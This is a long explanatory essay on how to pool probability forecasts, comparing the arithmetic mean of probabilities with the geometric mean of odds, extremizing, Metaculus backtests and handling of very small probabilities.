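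A later run on 899 questions gave similar results. All these pools weight recent forecasts more heavily, and the factors approximately minimise the log score.

| Rule | Factor | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | none | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | none | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |

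The geometric mean's lead fell from 0.006 to 0.001 on the Brier score and from 0.022 to 0.005 on the log score. Extremizing could therefore supply most of its advantage on Metaculus. The extremized arithmetic mean also beat the plain geometric mean on both scores, so someone who extremizes only one of the two means will probably prefer the extremized one.

The extremizing factors were fitted to the same questions used to score the pools, so the extremized pools look better than they would on new questions. This matters less for comparing the two means, because each had one factor to fit and gained about the same advantage from it. The larger problem is that the remaining gap between the means is small. With about 900 questions, a difference of 0.001 in the Brier score could easily be due to chance, and the difference of 0.005 in the log score might be too.

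It isn't surprising that only the log score still separated them. Suppose nine people say 1% and one says 50%. After extremizing by the factors in the table, the arithmetic mean gives 1.2% and the geometric mean gives 0.16%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, and the geometric mean's log score is better by 0.01. If the event does happen, the geometric mean's log score is worse by about 2. Its average log score is therefore better only if such events happen less than about once in 200 times.

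The ACES study is a better test in one respect, because it scored its corrections on questions it had not used to fit them. With both means recalibrated, averaging log odds still had a Brier score 0.008 better than averaging probabilities, a larger gap than the 0.006 between the plain means in the Metaculus table above. This is possibly because ACES kept forecasts as low as 0.1%, whereas the Metaculus script could not record anything below 1%. In the Melbourne and Good Judgment samples that Hanea and colleagues pooled, however, an extremized arithmetic mean was more consistent than the plain average of log odds. They didn't extremize the log odds, so the comparison gave the arithmetic mean an advantage.

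A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this with a simulation in which extremizing should have no role. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves randomly until a deadline. Each expert sees it at one random moment and reports it, without knowing how late that moment is. The expert who looked last knows everything the others know, so the best pooled forecast is that expert's. Nobody can tell who looked last, but more extreme forecasts tend to come from later moments. Averaging log odds, which gives these forecasts more influence, beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Its advantage grew as the probability became more volatile. Mennen at first thought the simulated experts were overconfident, but accepted that they were not.

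This shows that averaging log odds can be more accurate for a good reason, but it doesn't quite show that the advantage has nothing to do with extremity. The simulated experts are calibrated and disagree, so their arithmetic mean is underconfident, like the average of the 99% and 50% forecasts earlier. In that example, the forecaster who always said 50% knew nothing that the other one didn't, and both means still needed extremizing. A fairer comparison would extremize each mean by its best factor in the simulation too.

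### A factor chosen in advance

Fitting a factor to past questions risks overfitting, and with no past questions it is impossible. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), derived one from theory. Their rule moves the average away from the prior by a fixed factor, which approaches the square root of 3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. Applied to log odds, the rule is

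pooled log odds = prior log odds + 1.73 × (mean log odds − prior log odds)

This is the formula for independent evidence with 1.73 in place of n. When a hundred forecasters have separate evidence, the right factor is 100, and when they all have the same evidence, it is 1. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for the best factor, judging each one by the arrangement of evidence among the forecasters that makes it do worst. They measured performance by how close the pool's squared error comes to that of an ideal forecaster who has everyone's evidence.

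The adversary must obey one restriction, called projective substitutes. Roughly, each extra forecaster's evidence must add less when the group already has more. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, averaging under this condition is substantially better than trusting one expert at random, and extremizing away from the prior gives a better guarantee than any rule that doesn't use the prior can give.

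The condition is plausible for many crowds, but a card game shows how it can fail. A, B and C are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and say C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, so C has it and is certain to win. The first forecast raises C's chance only from 1/3 to 1/2, and the second adds more by raising it to 100%. Moving the average away from 50% can't help, because the average is exactly 50%. Moving it away from the prior of 1/3 by a factor of 1.73 raises it only to 62%.

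Another reason for caution about the number 1.73 is that Neyman and Roughgarden derived it for estimates of real-valued quantities, so it applies to log odds only by analogy. They also measured success by squared error, which isn't obviously the right measure for log odds. Neyman has said that the factor should ultimately come from data. He suspects that a rule would do better if it extremized less when forecasters agree closely, because close agreement suggests that they know the same things.

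The rule nevertheless did well on the 899 Metaculus questions. With 50% as the prior and no fitting, it had a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.351, almost the same as the scores for the geometric mean of odds with the best fitted factor. With 36% as the prior, it scored 0.106 and 0.340, better than every other rule tested. The Metaculus Prediction, the site's own more complicated pool, scored 0.111 and 0.361, but on only 774 of the questions.

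The 36% prior was the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which no one could have known exactly in advance. That share seems to have been fairly stable over time, so the advantage may be real. For a pooled forecast of 20%, the rule gives 12% with a prior of 36% and 8% with a prior of 50%. A pooled forecast of 50% rises to 60% with a prior of 36% and stays at 50% with a prior of 50%.

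The direction of this change is puzzling because using the lower prior raises every pooled forecast, and Metaculus forecasters at the time already gave "yes" too much probability. Perhaps a factor of 1.73 around 50% pushes low forecasts down too far. Fitting both a factor and a shift on older questions and scoring them on newer ones would show whether the prior had the effect expected from the theory.

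Where a site has no stable base rate, one suggestion is to use the final pooled forecast from an earlier version of the same question as the prior. Another is to ask well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, and use their pooled forecast as the prior for the experts' forecasts.

### Will the next crowd be underconfident too?

None of these gains persuaded the forecaster who wrote the Metaculus script. Extremizing was bound to help on the older questions, because the crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. Unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its past forecasts. That doesn't show that a factor chosen today will improve future forecasts, and a crowd that has been learning to be more confident may no longer need one.

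The choice of factor also matters. Extremizing the geometric mean of odds by 2.5 improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.115 but worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386. A factor of 2.5 turns a pooled forecast of 10% into 0.4%, so if the event happens, the log score is 5.5 instead of 2.3. A factor of 1.5 beat the unextremized pool on both scores. The researcher who tested it reported that it also won on the latest 330 questions, and estimated a roughly 70% chance that a factor fitted to the last 100 questions would win on the next 100.

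The forecaster who wrote the script then backtested that rule. For each question, the script found the factor that would have worked best on the previous 100 questions and applied it to the new one. Over the last 200 or so questions, the extremized pool did best, but its score was almost indistinguishable from those of the plain geometric mean of odds and the median. This is the most realistic test of extremizing on Metaculus, because it uses only what a person would have known at the time, and its result is much less favourable to extremizing than those of the tests that used hindsight.

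Other crowds may not be underconfident. Baron and colleagues later found data for which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were much too extreme. The MIT crowds are another example, since doubling the log odds made their forecasts worse.

When there is no track record, the way the forecasts were collected gives some guidance on how much to extremize. The forecaster who wrote the script thought that extremizing makes more sense when people can't see one another's forecasts, because visible forecasts are less independent. The model of shared evidence implies the same. Metaculus shows most forecasters the Community Prediction before they answer, which is a reason to use an extremizing factor close to 1 there. Private estimates from people with different sources probably justify a larger one.

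## Under what assumptions is each rule the right one?

The arithmetic mean of probabilities is exactly right if one forecaster has the correct probability and nobody can tell which one. The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members all learn the same news, because the pooled forecast then changes as one rational person's would. Few real crowds fit either description, and sometimes both means are far from the right answer. The assumptions still matter because many forecasts come from groups with no track record.

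### Pooling before or after the news

Two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. Both then hear news that they agree is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by 3, so 10% becomes 25% and 50% becomes 75%.

When news changes every forecaster's odds by the same factor, a group can either update its pooled forecast or pool the updated forecasts. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result either way, but the arithmetic mean of probabilities can give different results. Suppose two forecasters start at 10% and 50%, and the news triples their odds, which raises their forecasts to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of odds pools the old forecasts to 25%, which the news raises to 50%, and it also pools the new forecasts to 50%. The arithmetic mean of the old forecasts is 30%, which the news raises to 56%, but the arithmetic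 mean of the new forecasts is 50%.

This property of the geometric mean is external Bayesianity, and the proof takes two lines. If the news multiplies everyone's odds by K, then

new pooled odds = (K·o₁ × K·o₂ × … × K·oₙ)^(1/n)

= K × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) = K × old pooled odds

Albert Madansky proposed the requirement in a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*. He wanted a group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 meets the requirement.

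On yes/no questions, other rules besides the geometric mean of odds are externally Bayesian. If everyone's odds triple, the odds of the middle forecast triple too, so the median of an odd number of forecasts is externally Bayesian. So is an average of log odds that leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that the logarithmic pool is arguably the most natural externally Bayesian rule, but not the only one. Dietrich proves a similar uniqueness result in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, but he assumes at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover yes/no questions. External Bayesianity counts against the arithmetic mean but gives no reason to prefer the geometric mean to the median, and those two scored almost the same on recent Metaculus questions.

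Extremizing breaks the property. If a group raises its pooled odds to the power 1.55, the best factor for the geometric mean on Metaculus, it also raises K to that power, so news that triples everyone's odds multiplies the pooled odds by about 5.5. Extremizing away from a prior, such as a base rate, avoids this only if the group updates the prior on the same news. If the prior's odds also triple, the ratio between them and the forecasters' odds stays the same, and the pooled odds triple as they should.

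### One forecaster is right, but nobody knows which

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the clearest case for the arithmetic mean. Someone has several models or experts, believes that one of them is roughly correct, and has no idea which. If the experts say 1% and 10% and each has a 50% chance of being the right one, the probability of the event is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

Averaging the probabilities is exact here because it is the ordinary rule for combining exclusive cases. An expert who is more likely to be right gets more weight. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low under these assumptions.

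The assumptions are strong, though. The wrong expert's forecast must add nothing useful, and the forecasts themselves must provide no evidence about who is right.

Averaging is also exact only for the quantity that the experts forecast. Suppose the 1% and 10% are annual risks, which each expert believes will stay constant. Over ten years the experts' forecasts are 9.6% and 65%, and the average is 37%. Averaging the annual risks first and then assuming 5.5% every year gives 43%. The lower figure is right, because every year without the event makes the 10% expert less believable and the remaining risk smaller. The geometric mean is inconsistent in the same way, giving 28% if applied to the annual risks and 31% if applied to the ten-year risks.

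Alex Mennen objects to external Bayesianity. He argues that new evidence should increase our trust in the forecasters who expected it, and that the geometric mean ignores this by giving everyone the same weight before and after the evidence.

Suppose the people who forecast 10% and 50% both see news that had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The first person expected the news with probability 24% and the second with probability 40%. If exactly one of them has the right probability, and each was equally likely to be that person before the news, the chances are now 37.5% for the first and 62.5% for the second. With those weights, the arithmetic mean of their updated forecasts, 25% and 75%, is 56%. The group gets the same answer by averaging with equal weights first and then updating, so the order doesn't matter for the arithmetic mean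 if the weights are updated too. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order with equal weights. Using the new weights for the updated forecasts would give 57%, so it would no longer be externally Bayesian.

Mennen is therefore right about rival models, but not about forecasters who know different things. Suppose both people started at 50%, one found evidence that lowered the probability to 10%, and the other found nothing. The correct pooled forecast is 10%, and after the news triples the odds it is 25%. The person at 50% did expect the news more, but only because they hadn't seen the other's evidence, and the news gives no reason to trust either of them more or less than before.

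The researcher who recommended the geometric mean as a default replied that pooling adds no evidence about the experts. That is true of the pooling step, but Mennen's point is about the news, which can provide such evidence. The size of the effect depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If the two people had said 1% and 10%, the same news would have moved the weights only from 50–50 to 46–54.

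The philosophical literature is more critical of the arithmetic mean. Dietrich writes that its failure to follow Bayes' rule is "a death penalty for the averaging rule". Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling can be justified "procedurally" but not "epistemically", roughly meaning that it may be a fair way to combine opinions but not a good way to find the truth. Dietrich's criticism applies to a group that computes its forecast from the members' current probabilities by a fixed formula. Someone who keeps track of how likely each model is to be right, and uses those probabilities as weights in the average, follows Bayes' rule.

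### Probabilities that don't add up

Mennen's other main argument concerns questions with several possible outcomes. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts disagree about which:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, one outcome at a time | 32.47% | 32.47% | 32.47% |

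The last row adds up to only 97.4%. The rule also gives inconsistent results for combined outcomes. The experts' probabilities for "A or B" are 75%, 75% and 50%, which pool to 67.5% under the geometric mean of odds, but the separately pooled probabilities of A and B add up to 64.9%. The arithmetic mean gives two-thirds both ways, because any sum that holds for each expert's probabilities also holds for their average.

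Rescaling gives each outcome a probability of one third here, but Mennen objects that the result then depends on which questions the experts were asked. Asking them only about A gives a pooled probability of 32.5%. Asking about B and C as well raises it to 33.3%, though nobody has learned anything about A.

He adds that the change always raises the probability of A, because breaking "not A" into parts lowers the weight that the geometric mean gives it. In the example, the geometric mean of the three probabilities of "not A" is 65.5%, but the geometric means for B and C are 31.5% each, or 63.0% together. Someone who knows in advance that asking more questions will raise the probability of A should have raised it already.

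The difference in this example is less than a percentage point, but it can be very large. In a case from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, one expert gives three outcomes 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Pooling all three outcomes with the geometric mean gives the third one 94.6%. If the same experts forecast only whether the third outcome will happen, both give it 49.98%, and the pooled probability is also 49.98%.

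The larger number is the sensible one if the experts are well calibrated. One seems to have strong evidence against the first outcome and the other against the second, so nearly all the probability should go to the third. A yes/no question about the third outcome leaves that evidence out. Mennen is right that the geometric mean's answer depends on the list of outcomes, but here the longer list also includes more of what each expert knows. The arithmetic mean gives the third outcome 49.98% with either list, which is probably far too low.

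The rotating experts, by contrast, are symmetrical, so the right probability for each outcome is a third, and a group that asks only about A and pools to 32.5% makes a small error. The researcher who favours the geometric mean at first counted this example against it, but later decided that a pooling rule need not give consistent answers when outcomes are merged. A forecasting site can't ignore the inconsistency as easily, because it may have to publish probabilities for A, for B and for "A or B" at the same time.

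### What a single number leaves out

No average is right in general, because the same forecasts can call for different answers. In the card game described earlier, players A and B both say that C has a 50% chance of winning, but C is certain to win because neither of them has the king. If two people say 50% about a fair coin, however, the right answer is 50%. No formula that receives only the two numbers can give 100% for the card game and 50% for the coin. Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the card game, concluded that the right way to pool forecasts can't be determined without specifying how the forecasters' information is related.

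The geometric mean identifies the winner when the forecasts are pooled over all three players. Player A doesn't hold the king and has therefore lost, so A gives the three players 0%, 50% and 50%. Player B gives them 50%, 0% and 50%. The geometric mean is zero for both A and B, which leaves 100% for C after rescaling. The arithmetic mean gives 25%, 25% and 50%.

This is an instance of a general result. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that when people start from the same beliefs, geometric pooling can match what a full Bayesian would conclude from their opinions, while linear pooling can't, except in trivial cases. The match requires each person to give a probability for every possibility. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, give an example with two coin tosses. Both people start with probabilities of 1/3 each for two heads and two tails, and 1/6 for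 each mixed result. One sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Each now gives the true result, heads then tails, a probability of 1/3. The geometric mean over the four possible results gives it 100%, and the arithmetic mean gives it 1/3.

Pettigrew and Weisberg nonetheless think the result gives geometric pooling only limited support. Other formulas pass the same test, including one based on the harmonic mean. Also, someone who shares a probability for every possible sequence has in effect revealed which tosses they saw, so it would be easier to ask them what they saw.

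The arithmetic mean does well when the forecasters estimate a frequency from separate samples. Suppose one person has seen 90 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and another has seen 50 heads in 100 other tosses. The first gives the next toss about a 90% chance of heads, and the second gives it about 50%. Together they have seen 140 heads in 200 tosses, so the right forecast is about 70%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is 75%. As with the urn described earlier, more evidence about the coin's bias doesn't make heads on the next toss more certain.

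Yet geometric pooling also works on these samples if each person gives a probability for every possible bias of the coin, not only a forecast for the next toss. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that if both started from the same beliefs, the geometric pool of those probabilities is what someone would believe after seeing 70 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion is right, but the evidence gets the weight of 100 tosses instead of 200. Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them would count all 200. But if the two people pool again after more tosses, multiplying counts the old tosses twice, while averaging doesn't.

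Dietrich proves that no pooling rule can handle both shared and private information correctly when the group has probabilities only for the event itself. Two members might each learn something that triples their odds. If each privately learned something different, the group's odds should rise by a factor of nine. If both learned the same thing, the group's odds should only triple. The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

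The geometric mean of odds is right when forecasters share the same evidence, but it gives too little weight to evidence that only one of them has. With two forecasters, private evidence that triples one person's odds multiplies the pooled odds by only about 1.7. Most crowds have both shared and private evidence, so the extremizing factor that scores best on past questions is a compromise between the two cases.

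### One signal seen at different times

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested the rules on a simulated crowd with a great deal of shared information, in which each expert saw a changing probability at one random moment. The probability's expected later value always equals its current value, so an expert who reports what they see is calibrated without adjustment. Mennen initially called the experts overconfident because he mistook the changing probability for the log odds.

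A version small enough to work out by hand shows why averaging log odds helps. The probability starts at 50% and moves to 80% or 20% with equal chances. From 80%, it rises to 95% two times in three and otherwise falls back to 50%. From 20%, it falls to 5% two times in three and otherwise rises back to 50%. Two experts each see the probability at one of the three stages, chosen at random. One reports 80% and the other 50%.

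Suppose one person says 50% and another says 80%. The person who said 50% may have looked before the probability rose to 80%, in which case 80% is the latest information, or after it fell back, in which case 50% is. The first explanation is three times as likely, so the right pooled forecast is 72.5%. The arithmetic mean of probabilities is 65% and the geometric mean of odds is 66.7%. Both are too close to 50%, but the geometric mean is a little better. Extremizing was supposed to have no role in the simulation, but in the small version the geometric mean would need an extremizing factor of about 1.4 to reach 72.5% for these two reports.

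The result also depends on where the probability starts. Suppose it starts at 10%, then jumps to 50% one time in nine and falls to 5% otherwise. Again, each expert looks either before or after the change. If one says 10% and the other 50%, the one at 50% must have looked later, so 50% is the right forecast. The arithmetic mean, 30%, is closer to it than the geometric mean, 25%. When the probability falls instead, the geometric mean is slightly closer, at 7.1% against 7.5%. This advantage is too small to make up the difference, so the arithmetic mean has better expected Brier and log scores overall.

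In the original simulation, the probability starts in the middle, so forecasts nearer 0% or 100% tend to be better informed. For a rare event that occasionally becomes likely, the forecast nearer 50% may be better informed. This reversal comes from a single example with one sudden jump, and a probability that moved smoothly from 10% might behave differently. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every forecast close to zero reflects special knowledge. The reader who built the simulation also thought that theoretical models were at best weak evidence, and that the choice of rule should be tested on forecasts from the relevant setting.

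### Matching the pooling rule to the score

Each mean also corresponds to one of the two common scores. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, identifies the pooled forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over copying the forecast of one expert picked at random, whichever outcome occurs.

If two experts forecast 10% and 50%, copying one at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The expected log scores are 1.50 and 0.40. The table shows how much each mean improves on those scores.

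| Pooled forecast | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, event doesn't happen | Log score, event happens | Log score, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (arithmetic mean) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| 25% (geometric mean of odds) | −0.033 | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

By the Brier score, the arithmetic mean (30%) gains 0.040 over the average score of a randomly chosen expert, whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean (25%) gains more if the event doesn't happen, but does worse than a random expert, on average, if it does. By the log score, the geometric mean gains 0.112 either way, while the arithmetic mean could gain as little as 0.043. No other forecast has a larger guaranteed gain than the arithmetic mean by the Brier score or the geometric mean by the log score.

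Averaging probabilities guarantees the largest gain over a random expert under the Brier score, and averaging log odds does so under the log score. The difference between a forecaster's score if the event happens and their score if it doesn't is 1 − 2p for the Brier score, which is linear in the probability, and minus the log odds for the log score. Averaging probabilities therefore gives the pooled forecast the experts' average difference under the Brier score, and averaging log odds does the same under the log score. When the pooled forecast has this average difference, its gain over a random expert is the same whether or not the event happens. Any other forecast does better under one outcome only by doing worse under the other, so its guaranteed gain is smaller. The same holds if some experts have more weight, and Neyman and Roughgarden extend it to other proper scores, each of which has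 its own pooling rule.

The pool that matches a scoring rule can also be described as a compromise between the experts. For the log score, that pool is the geometric mean of odds, which gives the probability that, if true, would make the experts least wrong on average. The arithmetic mean of probabilities gives the chance of the event if one expert, picked at random, is correct, as in the case of rival models.

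The correspondence doesn't show that someone judged by the Brier score should use the arithmetic mean. A guaranteed gain is a cautious goal, and a rule with a smaller guarantee can do better on average if it usually favors the outcome that occurs. The geometric mean did better by both scores on Metaculus, and Neyman has said he would have expected this. He advises choosing the score and the pooling rule by the same judgment. Someone who thinks the difference between 1% and 0.01% is important has a reason to prefer the log score and the geometric mean, while someone who treats both as practically zero can use the Brier score and the arithmetic mean.

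### A flowchart for choosing

The researcher who recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default later drew a flowchart of exceptions, describing it as a best guess. The first step separates people's overall judgments from the results of models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For exclusive models, the researcher recommends the arithmetic mean of probabilities. For example, one model might forecast when AI will transform the economy assuming the technology grows out of today's language models, and another assuming it comes from simulated brains. If only one route can transform the economy first, averaging the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each route, is exactly right.

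In the flowchart, the default for overall judgments is the geometric mean of odds. If the group includes badly calibrated outliers, the recommended rule is the geometric mean of the remaining forecasts, or the median of all of them if the outliers can't be removed. If the group's past pooled forecasts have been underconfident, the recommendation is to extremize. The accompanying advice is to spend more effort on weighting forecasts by age and track record than on choosing a formula, and to publish the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles along with the number of forecasts.

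One reader objected that assumptions are often only partly mutually exclusive and that a person's overall judgment is itself a kind of model. The researcher answered, with some hesitation, that the right rule depends on how much the forecasters' information differs. The arithmetic mean suits models that divide reality into separate cases, and the geometric mean suits forecasts that each blend information from independent sources.

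The four nuclear war estimates that Luisa Rodriguez averaged are hard to place on the flowchart. The historical frequency of 1.4% a year is a simple model that assumes constant risk. The two surveys and the professional forecast are overall judgments by people who presumably knew about the historical frequency. The four sources also forecast somewhat different events, from any nuclear attack to a war with a million deaths. An analyst could defend either mean, and so report either 1.10% or 0.84%. The researcher warned against applying the flowchart blindly and then keeping the answer one prefers. The easiest way to avoid that is to choose the branch before calculating the results.

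## Which rule should be used for very small probabilities?

No published test appears to include enough disputed questions about rare events to show which pooling rule handles them better. The choice therefore depends on where a very low forecast comes from. If it comes from a well-calibrated person who knows something the others don't, the geometric mean of odds makes good use of it. If it may be a slip or the output of a flawed model, the geometric mean can make a serious risk look negligible, and the arithmetic mean of probabilities is safer.

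### One in a thousand or one in ten thousand

Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean barely changes, to 5.005%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.33%. The insider's evidence is about ten times stronger in the second case. The researcher who recommends the geometric mean as the default argues that the pooled forecast should reflect that difference.

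The arithmetic mean of probabilities can never be lower than the highest forecast divided by the number of forecasters. If one of two forecasters says 10%, the mean is at least 5%, even if the other says one in a billion.

Alex Mennen objected that the example is unfair because it assumes that the insider knows more, and anyone who knew that would give the insider more weight under either rule. This answers only part of the argument, because the extra weight lowers the pooled forecast under the arithmetic mean but the forecast still hardly depends on whether the insider says 0.1% or 0.01%. With 90% of the weight on the insider, the arithmetic mean is 1.09% in the first case and 1.01% in the second.

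The problem mostly affects small groups. A tenfold change in one small forecast changes the geometric mean by a factor of about 3.2 in a group of two, 1.26 in a group of ten and 1.02 in a group of a hundred.

### A prize of 500

Toby Ord thinks this sensitivity is a fault when somebody has to act on the pooled number. In his example, a person can take 10 for certain or a gamble that pays either 500 or nothing. Two experts put the probability of winning at 10% and 0.1%. By the arithmetic mean, the gamble is worth about 25, so the person should take it. By the geometric mean, it is worth about 5, so the person should refuse.

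If the lower expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is still 5% and the gamble is still worth 25. The geometric mean falls to about 0.001%, so even a gamble with a prize of 500,000 would be worth only about 5. Ord finds this crazy. If one of two experts sees a 10% chance of winning 500,000, he would take the gamble however low the other expert's probability was. If the other expert says exactly 0%, the geometric mean is zero and no prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking.

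Forecasts of exactly zero are common. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. Replacing each zero with a small probability stops a single zero from forcing the pooled probability to zero, but the result can then depend on which replacement the analyst chooses. With 0.1% in place of the zero, Ord's gamble is worth about 5, and with 0.01% it is worth less than 2.

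In such cases, Ord usually assumes that one of the experts has the right probability but nobody knows which, and then the arithmetic mean is exact. Under that assumption, any pooled forecast between the two implies some probability that the lower forecast is the right one. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean implies 50% and the geometric mean about 90%. If the lower forecast is one in a billion and the other is still 10%, the geometric mean implies 99.99%. The geometric mean therefore gives more weight to a forecast the more extreme it is. That is reasonable if people make bold claims only when they have strong evidence, but if bold claims are more likely to be mistakes, they should get less weight.

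The same arithmetic gives a more direct way to decide about the gamble, without choosing a pooling rule. The gamble is worth more than 10 if the chance of winning is above 2%. With experts at 10% and 0.1%, the chance is above 2% unless the decision-maker is at least 81% sure that the lower expert is right.

Linch, another participant in the discussion, gave an example in which three equally trusted sources estimate the chance that a particular problem will shut down an organisation within ten years at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 3.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. The lower figure is well below the rate at which organisations close for all reasons, so a manager who saw only that figure might reasonably not investigate the problem. Linch thought that not investigating would be too cavalier when one of the three sources put the chance at 10%.

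Wide disagreement among forecasters is a good reason to investigate a risk, regardless of the pooled probability. Whether to act on the risk is a separate decision.

### Would calibrated people disagree that much?

Ord extended the argument with an example in which two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday flat will collapse on any given night. One says 50% and the other says 0.00000000001%, or one in ten trillion. The geometric mean is about one in 3 million, which suggests the flat is safe, but Ord says nobody should sleep there.

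The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that competent forecasters would almost never disagree like this unless one of them had decisive information, such as having already seen how a coin landed, or something had gone badly wrong. If the person with the tiny number would bet a correspondingly large amount at those odds, Sempere would give that number a lot of weight and consider the geometric mean appropriate. He accepted that the arithmetic mean might be more robust for experts picked at random, who can be catastrophically wrong.

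Ord answered that scientific experts often do give such numbers. They model a situation, calculate a probability of one in a trillion, and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Good Metaculus forecasters might make that allowance, but he considers them a special case.

Suppose the expert's model gives one in a trillion, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and a 10% chance of the event if it does. The flaw alone contributes 0.1%, so the expert should report about 0.1%. If another expert says 10%, the geometric mean is about 1% with this correction and about 0.00003% without it. Most of the absurdity in Ord's examples comes from numbers that nobody should have reported, and correcting them before pooling helps more than changing the rule. But the correction requires a guess about how often such models fail, and the pooled forecast depends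 heavily on that guess.

One reader had practised mental arithmetic while recording his confidence in each answer, and found that all his errors were unpredictable slips, such as reading a plus as a minus. The chance of a slip is far higher than one in ten trillion. Another reader said that extreme forecasts deserve more trust when they are graded with a log score, because a single failure at 99.999999% confidence should ruin a forecaster's record. People whose one-off numbers will never be scored have no such reason to be careful.

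The same reader thought both surveyors must be wrong. A building with a 50% chance of falling down tonight would look like a ruin, and nobody would be renting it out. The arithmetic mean of 25% is therefore also unbelievable, and the reader suggested starting from how often rented flats collapse. That starting point is sensible, but it doesn't show that one in 3 million is safe to act on. If there is even a 1% chance the pessimistic surveyor is right, the risk is 0.5% a night, which is high enough to justify sleeping somewhere else.

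Sempere also suggested interviewing the subject experts instead of asking them for probabilities, giving the transcripts to people with a good forecasting record, and pooling those people's forecasts. The forecasters would allow for model error before their forecasts were pooled, and either mean would probably be less sensitive to a single outlier.

### Trimming and the median

An analyst who can't go back to the forecasters can still limit the effect of an outlier by dropping the highest and lowest forecasts (trimming) or by taking the median. The table compares these rules on three invented panels of seven people. In the first, the forecasts are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. The second replaces the 0.1% with one in a billion, and the third replaces the 10% with 60%.

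| Rule | Original panel | Lowest forecast is one in a billion | Highest forecast is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Arithmetic mean, trimmed | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, trimmed | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

One implausibly low forecast cuts the geometric mean to a seventh of its value, and one very high forecast nearly quadruples the arithmetic mean. The trimmed means and the median don't change in either case. Trimming also brings the two means much closer together, so the choice between them matters less.

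However, trimming also removes people who are right. The person at one in a billion may have made a typing error, but the person at 60% may have seen something that the other six missed, and a trimmed mean excludes both. Removing one forecast from each end also nearly always lowers the arithmetic mean for a rare event. In the original panel, dropping only the lowest forecast raises the mean from 2.5% to 2.9%, while dropping only the highest lowers it to 1.3%.

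In Linch's example, the median forecast is 0.1%, and trimming leaves only that forecast. Both results match the geometric mean, but they aren't independent support for it, since all three methods give little weight to the 10% forecast.

With very few forecasts, the choice between a robust rule, such as the median, and an ordinary one can matter more than the choice between the two means. One reader asked about forecasts of 1%, 1% and 60%. The arithmetic mean is 20.7%, the mean of a beta curve fitted to the three numbers is 21.8%, the geometric mean of odds is 5.1% and the median is 1%. No formula can determine whether the 60% is a mistake or a warning, so the analyst's time is best spent asking the person who gave it for their reasons.

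The median can also leave out unlikely but very large outcomes that a planner needs to know about. In 2022, Metaculus asked how many people would catch monkeypox that year, and 203 people gave ranges of possible numbers. The median of their combined forecast was about 248,000 infections. One forecaster calculated its mean and got about 1.7 million, because the crowd gave a 10% chance to at least 5 million. Somebody deciding how much vaccine to buy would care about that 10% chance. However, the forecaster suspected that most people had thought carefully about the middle of their range and hardly at all about its upper end, so the mean may depend on numbers that few of them had considered.

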